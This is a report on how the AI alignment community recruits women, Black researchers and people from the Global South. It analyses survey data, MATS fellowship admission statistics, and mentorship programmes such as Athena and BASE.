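# Outreach from the AI alignment community to underrepresented researchers: who is reached and what stands in the way

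## The alignment community, how people enter it, and who is missing

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of the work involves looking inside neural networks to see how they arrive at their outputs (interpretability) and testing models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour (evaluation). AI safety is the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. It covers alignment, evaluation and governance, and people disagree about which harms belong in it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences mention race.

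Most alignment researchers have been men living in a few rich countries. Since about 2022, some of them, and organisers elsewhere, have run fellowships, camps, courses and hackathons for women and for people in the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and Oceania). These programmes are a kind of field-building, or work that increases the number and quality of people in a research field.

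A group is underrepresented when its share of the field is well below its share of some comparison population, so whether a group qualifies depends on which population is chosen. Women are half of humanity but only about a quarter of the people American employers hire into AI jobs. If a field were 25 per cent women, they would be badly underrepresented compared with humanity but not compared with those hires.

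### Where the community came from

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological paper, traces the community to the early 2000s and to people who combined an interest in human-level AI with a set of moral ideas. These included effective altruism (EA), the movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of existential risks, which could end humanity or ruin its prospects. The paper says four activities hold the community together: web forums and career advising, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. Members post research on forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum and argue about it in the comments, so newcomers can read much of the field's thinking for free if they know the forums exist and read English comfortably.

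Philanthropists paid for much of the field's growth. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, an arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made large grants across the community, then dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, says that only a few dozen people worked on these risks full time in 2017. In a field that small, how a few groups recruit can determine who the first thousand members are.

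### The usual route in

The sociological paper opens with an imagined computer science student at an American research university, whose path resembles many real careers. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), finds the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports 329 responses in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named an EA conference and 11 per cent named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to start the field. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it included only people who were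 already working on these risks or seemed likely to. Someone who studied at a university without such a group had little chance of appearing in the sample.

After the first contact, people commonly take an introductory course that lasts some weeks, often online. They then do a research fellowship, which is a paid or mentored research period of weeks or months. Some go on to get a grant or a job. Marius, one of the people whose careers Asya describes, got a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, trained in machine learning, and began safety research in 2022 on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He did the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, a safety organisation. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard, met a researcher from Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS there and stayed on to work. Max planned to spend three days in the San Francisco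 Bay Area but stayed six weeks. The visit became an internship, and he took a semester off college for it.

The field's researchers, employers and events cluster mainly in the Bay Area and London. Max needed a passport or visa that let him extend his trip, and enough money to pause a degree. Asya's account describes what works for the people who succeed, and does not discuss these requirements.

AI safety employers rely heavily on personal connections when hiring. Late in 2025 MATS, whose fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. They said they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They explained that senior researchers are scarce, and an organisation that cannot spare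 anyone to train junior staff cannot risk a bad hire. Fellowships have therefore become long job trials, and capable people whom nobody in the hubs has met are at a large disadvantage.

The number of people trying to enter the field is also growing. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce in 2025.

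Personal ties bring in women as well as men. In the EA movement's own 2024 survey, 52 per cent of women said that personal contacts had been important in getting them involved, against 43 per cent of men. Non-White respondents more often credited sources they could reach from anywhere, such as EA's virtual programmes, which 12 per cent of them mentioned, against about 6 per cent of White respondents. Few EA members do alignment research, but these figures give some reason to think that different groups enter the alignment community in different ways.

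### The recruitment funnel and counterfactual impact

A recruitment funnel is the series of stages from hearing of the field to applying to a programme, being admitted, finishing it and working in the field. In an invented example, 400 women hear of a fellowship for women, 100 apply, 20 get places, 16 finish, and 8 work in alignment a year later. The largest loss is the 300 women who hear of the fellowship but don't apply. An organiser who knew only that few women end up in the field might redesign the selection test, when a clearer advertisement would have done more.

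A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference it made compared with what its participants would have done without it, so counting the eight women in work is not enough to measure what the fellowship achieved. Suppose the organisers also track the 20 women who came closest to getting a place and missed, and 5 of them work in alignment a year later. The best estimate of the fellowship's effect is then three additional researchers. Even that may be too high, because the women who got in were presumably a little stronger to begin with. Choosing at random among applicants of equal merit would remove that doubt.

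Suppose that only 10 of the 20 fellows answer the follow-up questionnaire, including all 8 who found work in the field. The organisers would report that 80 per cent of respondents work in the field, when only 40 per cent of all fellows do. Showing that outreach worked therefore requires a comparison group, a follow-up period long enough for careers to take shape, and a response rate high enough that the missing answers could not change the conclusion.

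If employers have a fixed number of junior posts, the three additional women may take posts that three other people would have filled. The field's make-up would then change but its size would not, so outreach would meet the aim of widening membership but not the aim of producing more research.

Claims of impact in this field rarely rest on evidence of that kind. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates the impact of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of those people just 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it. 80,000 Hours also puts the whole field at a little over 1,000 people in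 2025, so either nearly everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course or the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety role.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey received 123 replies. MATS warns that the people who chose to answer lean heavily towards the engaged and successful, and that alumni's opinions of what the fellowship did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

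The fullest demographic picture of alignment researchers dates from spring 2024, when Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the answers of about 125 of them in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three worked at AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment agenda. They recruited nearly all respondents by posting a Google form on LessWrong, and they gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. At the same time, AE Studio surveyed about 250 members of the EA movement who did no technical alignment work.

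Men outnumbered women almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers and about 2 to 1 in the EA sample. Berg and colleagues also describe the alignment sample as 84 per cent male, which fits a ratio of 9 to 1 only if about 7 per cent of respondents gave another answer or none. These figures imply that the alignment sample included roughly a dozen women. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30.

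A member of the MATS team asked whether the gender ratio was less lopsided among newer entrants. AE Studio's reply is loosely worded, but it seems to put the ratio of men to women at about 5 to 1 among people with less than six months' experience, 8 to 1 among those with less than a year, and near 9 to 1 at the other cut-offs. The lower ratios among newcomers would be encouraging, but they are based on very few people. About three quarters of the sample had done alignment work for more than a year, which leaves around 30 newcomers. At 8 to 1, only three or four of them would be women, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio noticeably.

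Commenters debated whether the 125 respondents represented the field. One reader, who had started the questionnaire and given up, expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests, and any leaders among them to run small, informal organisations. This reader thought busy senior people would not give their time or candid answers to a little-known company. AE Studio replied with a list of some two dozen employers and programmes that had at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and pointed out that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their work.

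AE Studio has the slightly stronger case in this exchange. One respondent from OpenAI does not make a sample representative of OpenAI. The charity payments came to $3,720, or 93 people, so perhaps a quarter of the respondents did not meet the company's own eligibility requirement of current grant funding. But 125 people is a large share of a technical field that had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Neither side discussed whether men are more likely than women to read LessWrong and answer a form there, which matters most for the gender figure. If they are, the ratio of 9 men to 1 woman overstates the gap.

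The EA half of the exercise gives a partial check on how well the sample represents the community. The movement's own, much larger survey has found about 69 per cent men in recent years, close to AE Studio's 2 to 1 ratio of men to women. AE Studio's forum sample was evidently less accurate on opinions. A commenter on the EA Forum version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had data from larger samples, said its finding that EAs rank AI risk below animal welfare was overstated.

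AE Studio also found that the women in its alignment sample were slightly less likely than the men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. Berg and colleagues treat these differences as a reason to recruit more women, because the field may be missing ideas as well as people. The argument is plausible, but a dozen women are too few to support it. A simpler reason for outreach is that able people are not finding their way into the field.

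No newer count of the whole field seems to exist. The closest is MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, in which women were about 31 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants who gave a gender. But those applicants were trying to enter the field, while AE Studio counted people already in it. The 2024 figure is therefore best read as a historical baseline.

That share, roughly one in ten, is low even for computing. Women were about 29 per cent of authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, according to a 2020 estimate cited in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026). LinkedIn data in WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) put women at 26 per cent of American AI hires in 2025, and at 18 per cent of hires with the title "member of technical staff", which many AI companies give to their researchers and engineers.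 The share is also lower than in the EA sample, which suggests that alignment's recruitment from EA does not by itself explain the imbalance, and that something also led women in EA to drop out on the way to technical research or kept them from starting.

### Whom early outreach reached

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, did some of the first systematic outreach to ordinary machine-learning researchers. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks of advanced systems. Gates found 92 of them through lists of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a set of eleven such conversations, shows the method. Gates contacted researchers by cold email, paid them,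 and spoke with them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, laying out some reasons for concern about long-term risks.

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 8 were women and 2 gave another gender. Gates used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for where they came from. Comparing it with where they worked in 2022 shows how much people in the profession had already moved between countries.

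| Country | First degree | Place of work in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 57 |
| China | 11 | 4 |
| India | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Canada | 6 | 9 |
| Germany | 5 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Iran | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Israel | 3 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Turkey | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Countries with one interviewee each | 16 | 10 |

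Eleven of the interviewees had studied in India and at most one still worked there. No country in Africa or Latin America had more than one interviewee who had studied there, or more than one who worked there. Outreach that starts from the author lists of leading conferences can reach many people who grew up in Asia, but mostly after they have moved to North America or Europe.

It is hard to know how much of the gender imbalance came from the conferences and how much from the invitation. Gates recalled a response rate usually under 5 per cent for the conference sample and thought it had tilted the interviews towards friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work, wanted the money or had time to spare. The email did not mention AI safety, so it cannot have put off people who disliked the topic. But with so few replies, the 8 women are a poor guide to the share of women among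 the people Gates approached.

Unlike much later work, the project followed up with its interviewees. Five or six months afterwards, 51 per cent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. The project had no comparison group, and some of these people might have changed their minds in 2022 anyway. Of the 55 who gave an answer about working on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested, but nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a concrete research question or some incentive.

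### Earlier diversity efforts in effective altruism

Organisers in EA worked to broaden the movement's narrow membership for years before anyone did the same for alignment. In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main conferences, asked a summer intern to work out how to support demographic diversity, especially at those events, and drew up an early code of conduct. Conferences in Hong Kong and Nairobi followed in 2016, and from about 2018 the conferences had meetups for women and non-binary people and for people of colour. A conversation at one of these meetups led in 2019 to Magnify Mentoring, which pairs women, non-binary and trans people with mentors. Employers tried wording job advertisements more neutrally and hiding names in the first round, though several said that hiding names did not seem to bring more people from underrepresented backgrounds through. The London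 group's attendance figures from 2016 to 2018 showed that women were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to come back, and much less likely to attend socials and strategy meetings. Travel grants in 2022 helped people from poorer countries attend conferences, until the collapse of FTX made money scarce. Men's share of respondents to the movement's survey fell from about 75 per cent in the early years to about 69 per cent, a modest change that cannot be attributed to any one of these measures. Athena, a mentorship programme for women in alignment research, opened in 2024.

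### Groups with no usable data

Berg and colleagues give rough figures for the gender, age and politics of alignment researchers. About 55 per cent of their sample identified as progressive and only four people as conservative. Their gender ratio covers only men and women, and no sample has enough non-binary researchers to support a percentage.

There seems to be no field-wide figure for race and ethnicity. MATS collects this information from applicants, but many in one recent cohort left it blank, and most of the groups are small. Silva counted what papers discuss, not who wrote them. The EA movement surveys its members' race and country, and in 2020 it found that 69 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia or Canada. Alignment researchers may be either more or less concentrated in these countries.

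AE Studio asked its respondents about where they lived, but its write-up gives no breakdown by country. Data from neighbouring fields are not much better. In its 2017 statistics, the Association for Computational Linguistics put Europe, Africa and the Middle East into a single group with 19 per cent of the total, so readers cannot tell what Africa's share was. Nobody seems to have collected data on family income or disability in alignment.

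People who have never heard of the field are the least visible, since they appear in no programme's records. Gates's interviews with researchers who had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences give a rough idea of how many there might be. Of those interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Two thirds of them worked in the United States or Canada.

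## Who applies to the MATS fellowship and who is admitted

More than 500 researchers have taken part in MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) since late 2021. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) offered fellows twelve weeks of research in Berkeley, in London or remotely, under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, a private room, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows stay on for another six to twelve months.

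These terms remove several of the costs of reaching a hub. MATS accepts applicants of all nationalities and, for its next cohort, also covers a US visa for fellows who need one. About half of its fellows are international, but that category would include both Canadians and Kenyans, and MATS's guide doesn't break it down by country. The acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to a forum comment, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

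### The source of the applicant data

The applicant data come from 31 short, unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026. They are hosted at a generic web address, not on MATS's website, and MATS does not seem to have published the figures anywhere else. The analyses are almost certainly MATS's own work, because whoever wrote them had the application forms and the mentors' private ratings of fellows, and mentions a labelling step on the "Sanyu-side" (Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process at MATS). Their stated purpose was to help design the next round of selection, so MATS (2026) is best read as an internal working document, though it is public.

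The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, whose counts are more trustworthy. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44 to 35 per cent.

### How the summer 2026 selection worked

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants.

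In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or technical governance. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applicants against written rubrics. For the empirical track, the largest, MATS combined the scores into one number:

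composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was half machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field who otherwise scored the same as someone who had worked on alignment would get 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80 of that person's composite score. Able people from other fields could still get through, but they had to make up the difference elsewhere.

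In the third stage, roughly the top 600 applied to particular streams, along with some people who had arrived by other routes. Mentors reviewed these applicants, sometimes with interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts both groups as having passed the mentors' bar.

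### Women among applicants and among those who passed

MATS has gender figures for four cohorts. The last row of the table totals the counts. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, the underlying pass rates that fit each count reasonably well.

| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 126 of 517 (24%) | 14 of 126: 11.1% (6.7–17.8) | 31 of 377: 8.2% (5.9–11.4) |
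| 8 (summer 2025) | 228 of 845 (27%) | 12 of 228: 5.3% (3.0–9.0) | 42 of 597: 7.0% (5.2–9.4) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 205 of 700 (29%) | 21 of 205: 10.2% (6.8–15.2) | 45 of 484: 9.3% (7.0–12.2) |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 30 of 430: 7.0% (4.9–9.8) | 76 of 918: 8.3% (6.7–10.2) |
| All four | 989 of 3,435 (29%) | 77 of 989: 7.8% (6.3–9.6) | 194 of 2,376: 8.2% (7.1–9.3) |

Women passed slightly more often than men in two cohorts and slightly less often in the other two. Over all four, men's pass rate was 0.4 percentage points higher. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.4 points in men's favour to 1.6 points in women's, so the true difference could be zero or large enough to matter when only one applicant in twelve passes. The remaining 70 applicants were non-binary, and 7 of them passed, which is too few to compare.

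Nearly all of the difference between the numbers of women and men who pass arises because fewer women apply. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 81 would have passed instead of 77. If as many women as men had applied, about 185 women would have passed at the women's actual rate.

That conclusion takes equal numbers of men and women as the standard. Women made up 31 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants, slightly more than their 26 per cent share of American AI hires in 2025. By the standard of the AI profession, MATS attracts its fair share of women, and most of the shortfall arises earlier, in who studies and works in computing. An organiser who wants to exceed the profession's ratio would have to recruit from other disciplines, whose applicants lose points for having less closely related experience.

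The figures are also hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, in which men outnumbered women nine to one. Women were about 28 per cent of the people who met the mentors' standard and gave a gender. Earlier intakes may have had a higher share of men, women may leave the field sooner, or the survey may have reached too few women. MATS's data start too late, and stop too early in people's careers, to explain the difference.

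Women's share has risen in every cohort. Among those who gave their gender, the number of women rose from 126 in cohort 7 to 430 in cohort 10, while the number of men rose from 377 to 918. MATS says it cannot tell whether its own efforts or a change in who is interested caused the shift.

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues defended a demanding application, even though it would discourage some promising candidates, because mentors' time was scarce and they would rather lose a strong applicant than admit a weak one. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the form so that most people could finish in an hour or two, and completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210. Interest in AI safety was growing anyway, so the shorter form can't explain the whole increase. Women's share rose by only two percentage points, which suggests that the length of the form was not what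 had kept them away.

### What equal pass rates can hide

Similar pass rates do not prove that selection was fair. If women applied only when they were nearly sure they qualified, while more men took a chance, the women who applied would be stronger on average. A fair process would then pass them more often than men, so equal rates would mean that women had faced a higher bar. If the women who applied were instead weaker on average, equal rates would mean that they had faced a lower bar.

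Comparing mentors' later ratings of the men and women they took on would be one way to check whether women faced a higher bar. If they did, the women admitted should have better ratings than the men. MATS has ratings for cohorts 7 to 9, but they cover only 76 to 106 fellows per cohort, perhaps a quarter of them women, so the comparison would be rough.

Missing answers are a bigger problem. About 41 per cent of the people who completed an application in these four cohorts have no gender recorded in the table. In summer 2026, roughly 183 people received an offer or a waiting-list place, but the table includes only 107 of them. The 76 or so who are missing are more than twice the number of women known to have passed that year. If women who expected to do well were especially likely or unlikely to leave the question blank, the true pass rates could differ noticeably from the recorded ones.

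"Passed" also means different things for different cohorts. MATS used a stand-in for the mentors' decision for cohorts 7 and 8, and had the actual decision only for cohorts 9 and 10. The later figures count offers and waiting-list places together, so they would not show whether men tended to get offers while women were put on the waiting list. The table also does not show how men and women did at each stage. If a language model marked women down in the second stage and mentors favoured them in the third, the two effects could cancel out.

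There is little evidence that the move to central review helped or harmed women. MATS describes the new process as partly blinded, meaning that reviewers did not see everything about an applicant's identity. In the three cohorts before the change, 8.4 per cent of women and 8.1 per cent of men passed. In the first cohort after it, 7.0 per cent of women and 8.3 per cent of men passed. Chance could easily produce a change of that size.

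### What men and women wanted to work on

Among 719 applicants to the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave a gender, mechanistic interpretability was the research interest most skewed towards men, and AI governance was the most skewed towards women. One suggested explanation is that applicants come from fields with different gender balances. Software engineering and physics are about 80 per cent male and mathematics about 60 per cent, while the humanities are about 60 per cent female.

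Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with one another and with people, also leaned towards women. That loosely fits the views on control and coexistence that Berg and colleagues found among women, but an interest in how agents cooperate is not the same as holding those views. The 719 are also only about a third of those who completed applications in those two rounds.

These preferences make the overall pass rates harder to interpret. MATS notes that streams were less likely to want applicants to its policy and governance tracks. If women apply to those tracks more often, they could do as well as men within every track, or better, and still pass slightly less often overall. A table of pass rates by gender within each track would show whether this is happening. It would also help organisers choose what to offer, because a programme that teaches only interpretability is teaching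 the subject whose appeal differs most by gender.

### A coding test that predicts admission

From winter 2023–24, MATS paid the company CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming skills. At first MATS could afford to test only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to choose whom to test. MATS later tested far more widely.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants' CodeSignal scores predicted who was admitted. In cohorts 7, 8 and 9, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 71, 70 and 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Among participants, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

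This is somewhat weaker evidence for dropping the test than MATS takes it to be, because mentors rate only the people who get in. In winter 2023–24, 40 per cent of accepted scholars had a perfect score, against 15 per cent of applicants, which left little difference among the scholars for the test to detect. Mentors who accept a low scorer have also usually seen some other strength, which lowers the correlation further. The results show that the test is a poor guide to which fellows will do best, but it may still help identify applicants who could do the work.

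The coding test can hurt or help outsiders. Someone who has never practised timed programming exercises may lose a place for a weakness that no mentor would later have noticed. But applicants are not scored on where they studied or whom they know. In summer 2026 MATS let 14 empirical applicants with top coding scores into the third stage although they had missed the usual cut. Streams wanted 5 of them (36 per cent), compared with 19 per cent of all empirical applicants at that stage, though with only 14 people the plausible range is 16 to 61 per cent. In the three cohorts that used the standard test, women passed at about the same rate as men, so it did not obviously disadvantage them overall.

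MATS still uses some form of test. Applicants to the empirical track for the cohort starting in January 2027 could have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours, which is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job or small children.

### References, contacts and shared views

Applicants could name up to two referees, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts the referees by employer and compares how often at least one stream ranked the applicant. Of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, 19.6 per cent were ranked, against 7.2 per cent of everyone else. The difference was smaller for applicants with a referee in academic machine learning, at 11.3 per cent against 7.1 per cent for those without one. Applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI were ranked less often than those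 without one, at 4.4 per cent against 9.2 per cent. People with a referee in AI safety made up 11 per cent of applicants and 26 per cent of those ranked.

Some of this advantage must reflect experience, because people who have worked at a safety organisation know more about the subject and would probably have done better than other applicants even without a referee. All references combined only modestly predicted which third-stage applicants the streams chose.

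MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only cohort 9. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee in AI safety an average rating of 7.65, and the 54 without one an average of 7.31. After MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not help predict the mentors' ratings. MATS still recommends showing this information more prominently to the mentors who make the final choice. Judging by MATS's own results, this would further advantage well-connected applicants and barely improve the choice of fellows.

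Applicants also had to rank a list of AI risks by importance, and MATS scored each answer by how close it was to a reference order. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams wanted 15.1 per cent of applicants in the closest fifth and 3.8 per cent of those in the furthest fifth. MATS uses the question to find people who want to work on AI safety for what it considers the right reasons, which a fellowship with a mission may reasonably do. But someone who learned about AI from the community's forums and courses is more likely to know the expected order than an equally able researcher who didn't, and people who disagree with that order lose marks.

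By contrast, how many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference to whether they were admitted. This matters for organisers of introductory courses for underrepresented groups, because another course on a CV seems to help an applicant much less than having a researcher in the field who can vouch for them.

Working directly with a mentor counts for even more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs his own training phase and selects from its participants. In summer 2026, streams still wanted 8 of the 14 trainees of his who failed MATS's central scoring. They wanted none of the other 892 empirical applicants who failed it and had no special route forward. Nanda had watched his trainees do research, which is better evidence than an application form, so this need not be favouritism. But people without a similar chance to work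 with a mentor depend on how a language model scores their application.

In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams wanted 15.2 per cent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers. This may be because stronger candidates are more willing to try again. If reapplying itself also helps, people who take a first rejection as final, perhaps because they know nobody who got in on a second attempt, miss that benefit.

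The fellowship then gives graduates the contacts they need next. In MATS's alumni survey, 24 people said the programme gave them professional connections and 21 said it gave them a reference from their mentor, though the most common answer, from 32 people, was better research or technical skills.

### Race and ethnicity

MATS's data on race support no conclusion because the groups are small and many entries are blank. So few applicants pass that the rate for a small group is very uncertain. If 5 of 60 applicants from a group passed, the pass rate would be 8 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 18 per cent. The group could then plausibly have either half or twice the usual chance of passing.

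Black in AI is a large machine learning network that an alignment programme could recruit through, though there is no sign that any has. According to *Strengthening AI Diversity*, by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the network's funders, Black in AI began after the AI researcher Timnit Gebru counted six Black people among 8,500 at the 2016 NeurIPS conference. By about 2021 it had 3,800 members in more than 50 countries. In that year's admissions cycle it helped more than 200 graduate school applicants and pressed universities to drop an expensive entrance exam. Berkeley did so, and 8 of the 13 Black students in one incoming computer science class had been through Black in AI's academic programme, but nobody knows how many of the eight would have got in anyway.

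Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), an alignment programme for Black researchers, started in late 2025. Two of its three founders had managed research at MATS. Within about two months, according to BASE's *Project Pitch*, more than 400 people had filled in a form to express interest in a fellowship and more than 50 had applied to be mentors. Filling in a form takes little effort, but 400 responses make it hard to attribute Black researchers' absence to a lack of interest. BASE is also open to people outside rich countries. It timed one of its two weekly reading groups for West and East Africa, and Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) describes the second round as fully remote and open to Black people worldwide.

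Money has been the main obstacle. BASE asked for $350,950 to launch, including $144,000 in stipends for 30 fellows. Its later appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, reported raising about $15,000 in twelve months, as much as the stipend MATS paid one summer 2026 fellow. Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS and an adviser to BASE, gave $10,000 of that, and Jim Chapman, who leads operations at MATS, gave $1,000. BASE still trained a first cohort of twenty. It had aimed for at least 60 per cent of fellows to go on to another fellowship, an internship or a job, but it does not seem to have published how many did.

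## Athena, a mentorship programme for women

Women who apply to MATS get in about as often as men, and applicants with a referee in the field do better than those without one. Athena is a mentorship programme that tries to prepare more women for alignment research and to connect them with people who could be referees. Claire Short, a former MATS fellow who had also managed operations for another fellowship in Berkeley, founded it in late 2023. *Announcing Athena* (Short, 2023) invited applications from women and people of other marginalised genders who had some research or technical industry experience but little or no experience in alignment.

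A mentorship programme for women, non-binary people and trans people in the neighbouring subject of AI forecasting preceded Athena. Epoch AI (2023), a research group that studies trends in AI, announced it in June 2023 with the Forecasting Research Institute.

### How the programme works

Applicants filled in a form, interviewed with Short and another AI safety researcher, and sometimes met a possible mentor. The first round began in early 2024 with a week's retreat in Oxford, and Short offered travel money to people who could not otherwise come. Two months of remote mentoring followed, with weekly research talks and a planned hour a week with a mentor. On its sign-up form, Athena asks mentors to discuss the fellow's research every week or two, and to introduce the fellow to people in the field where this would help.

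Short reported on Manifund, a public crowdfunding site for charitable projects, that the first round had 12 mentors, 13 fellows and 2 "retreat fellows". The ratio of mentors to fellows was about the same as at MATS. More than 25 people came to Oxford, including new speakers each day.

Athena had at least two sources of funding. One was Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which also advises Tallinn, lists a Lightspeed grant of $52,400 for "Short Women in AI Safety", with $30,400 in the first instalment. Short told donors on Manifund that this was only part of what she had asked for. She also raised $20,000 through Manifund, according to *Claire Short*, the site's record of her projects. If she received both sums in full, they came to about $5,600 per fellow, little more than a third of what MATS paid each summer 2026 fellow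 in stipend alone.

Short hoped to hold a second round in January or February 2025 and to include governance research. She raised $8,000 for it on Manifund, which reopened the appeal at the request of Ryan Kidd of MATS. The next round Athena advertised was for autumn 2025. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, a listing on an EA opportunities board, gave a deadline of 25 August. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, Athena's web page for applicants, described ten weeks of remote mentoring from 14 October to 22 December, at 20 hours a week or more, with the retreat in November. All the fellows quoted on that page are from 2024, so the early 2025 round probably never ran. Athena does not seem to have published how many women took part in autumn 2025 or what they did next.

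### The barriers Short named

Short said she had based the programme mainly on interviews with women in alignment and in EA. The problems she listed in her announcement were implicit and explicit bias, isolation, a lack of women in the field to look up to, different obligations at home, and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues. She does not seem to have published the interviews or said how many there were, so others cannot judge how common each problem was.

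Bias in formal selection has the least support. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the announcement cited a large review of research on academic science, in which women who applied for posts in male-dominated subjects did at least as well as men. For example, an audit of American and Canadian computer science in 2003 found that women with new doctorates applied for 6 academic jobs on average and men for 25, and that women got 0.55 offers per application against 0.19 for men. People who apply for fewer jobs probably choose them more carefully, so the higher success rate does not prove that departments favoured women. Another commenter pointed out that the review found that men had an advantage in two of the six areas it covered. Still, MATS's nearly equal pass rates are also evidence against bias in selection.

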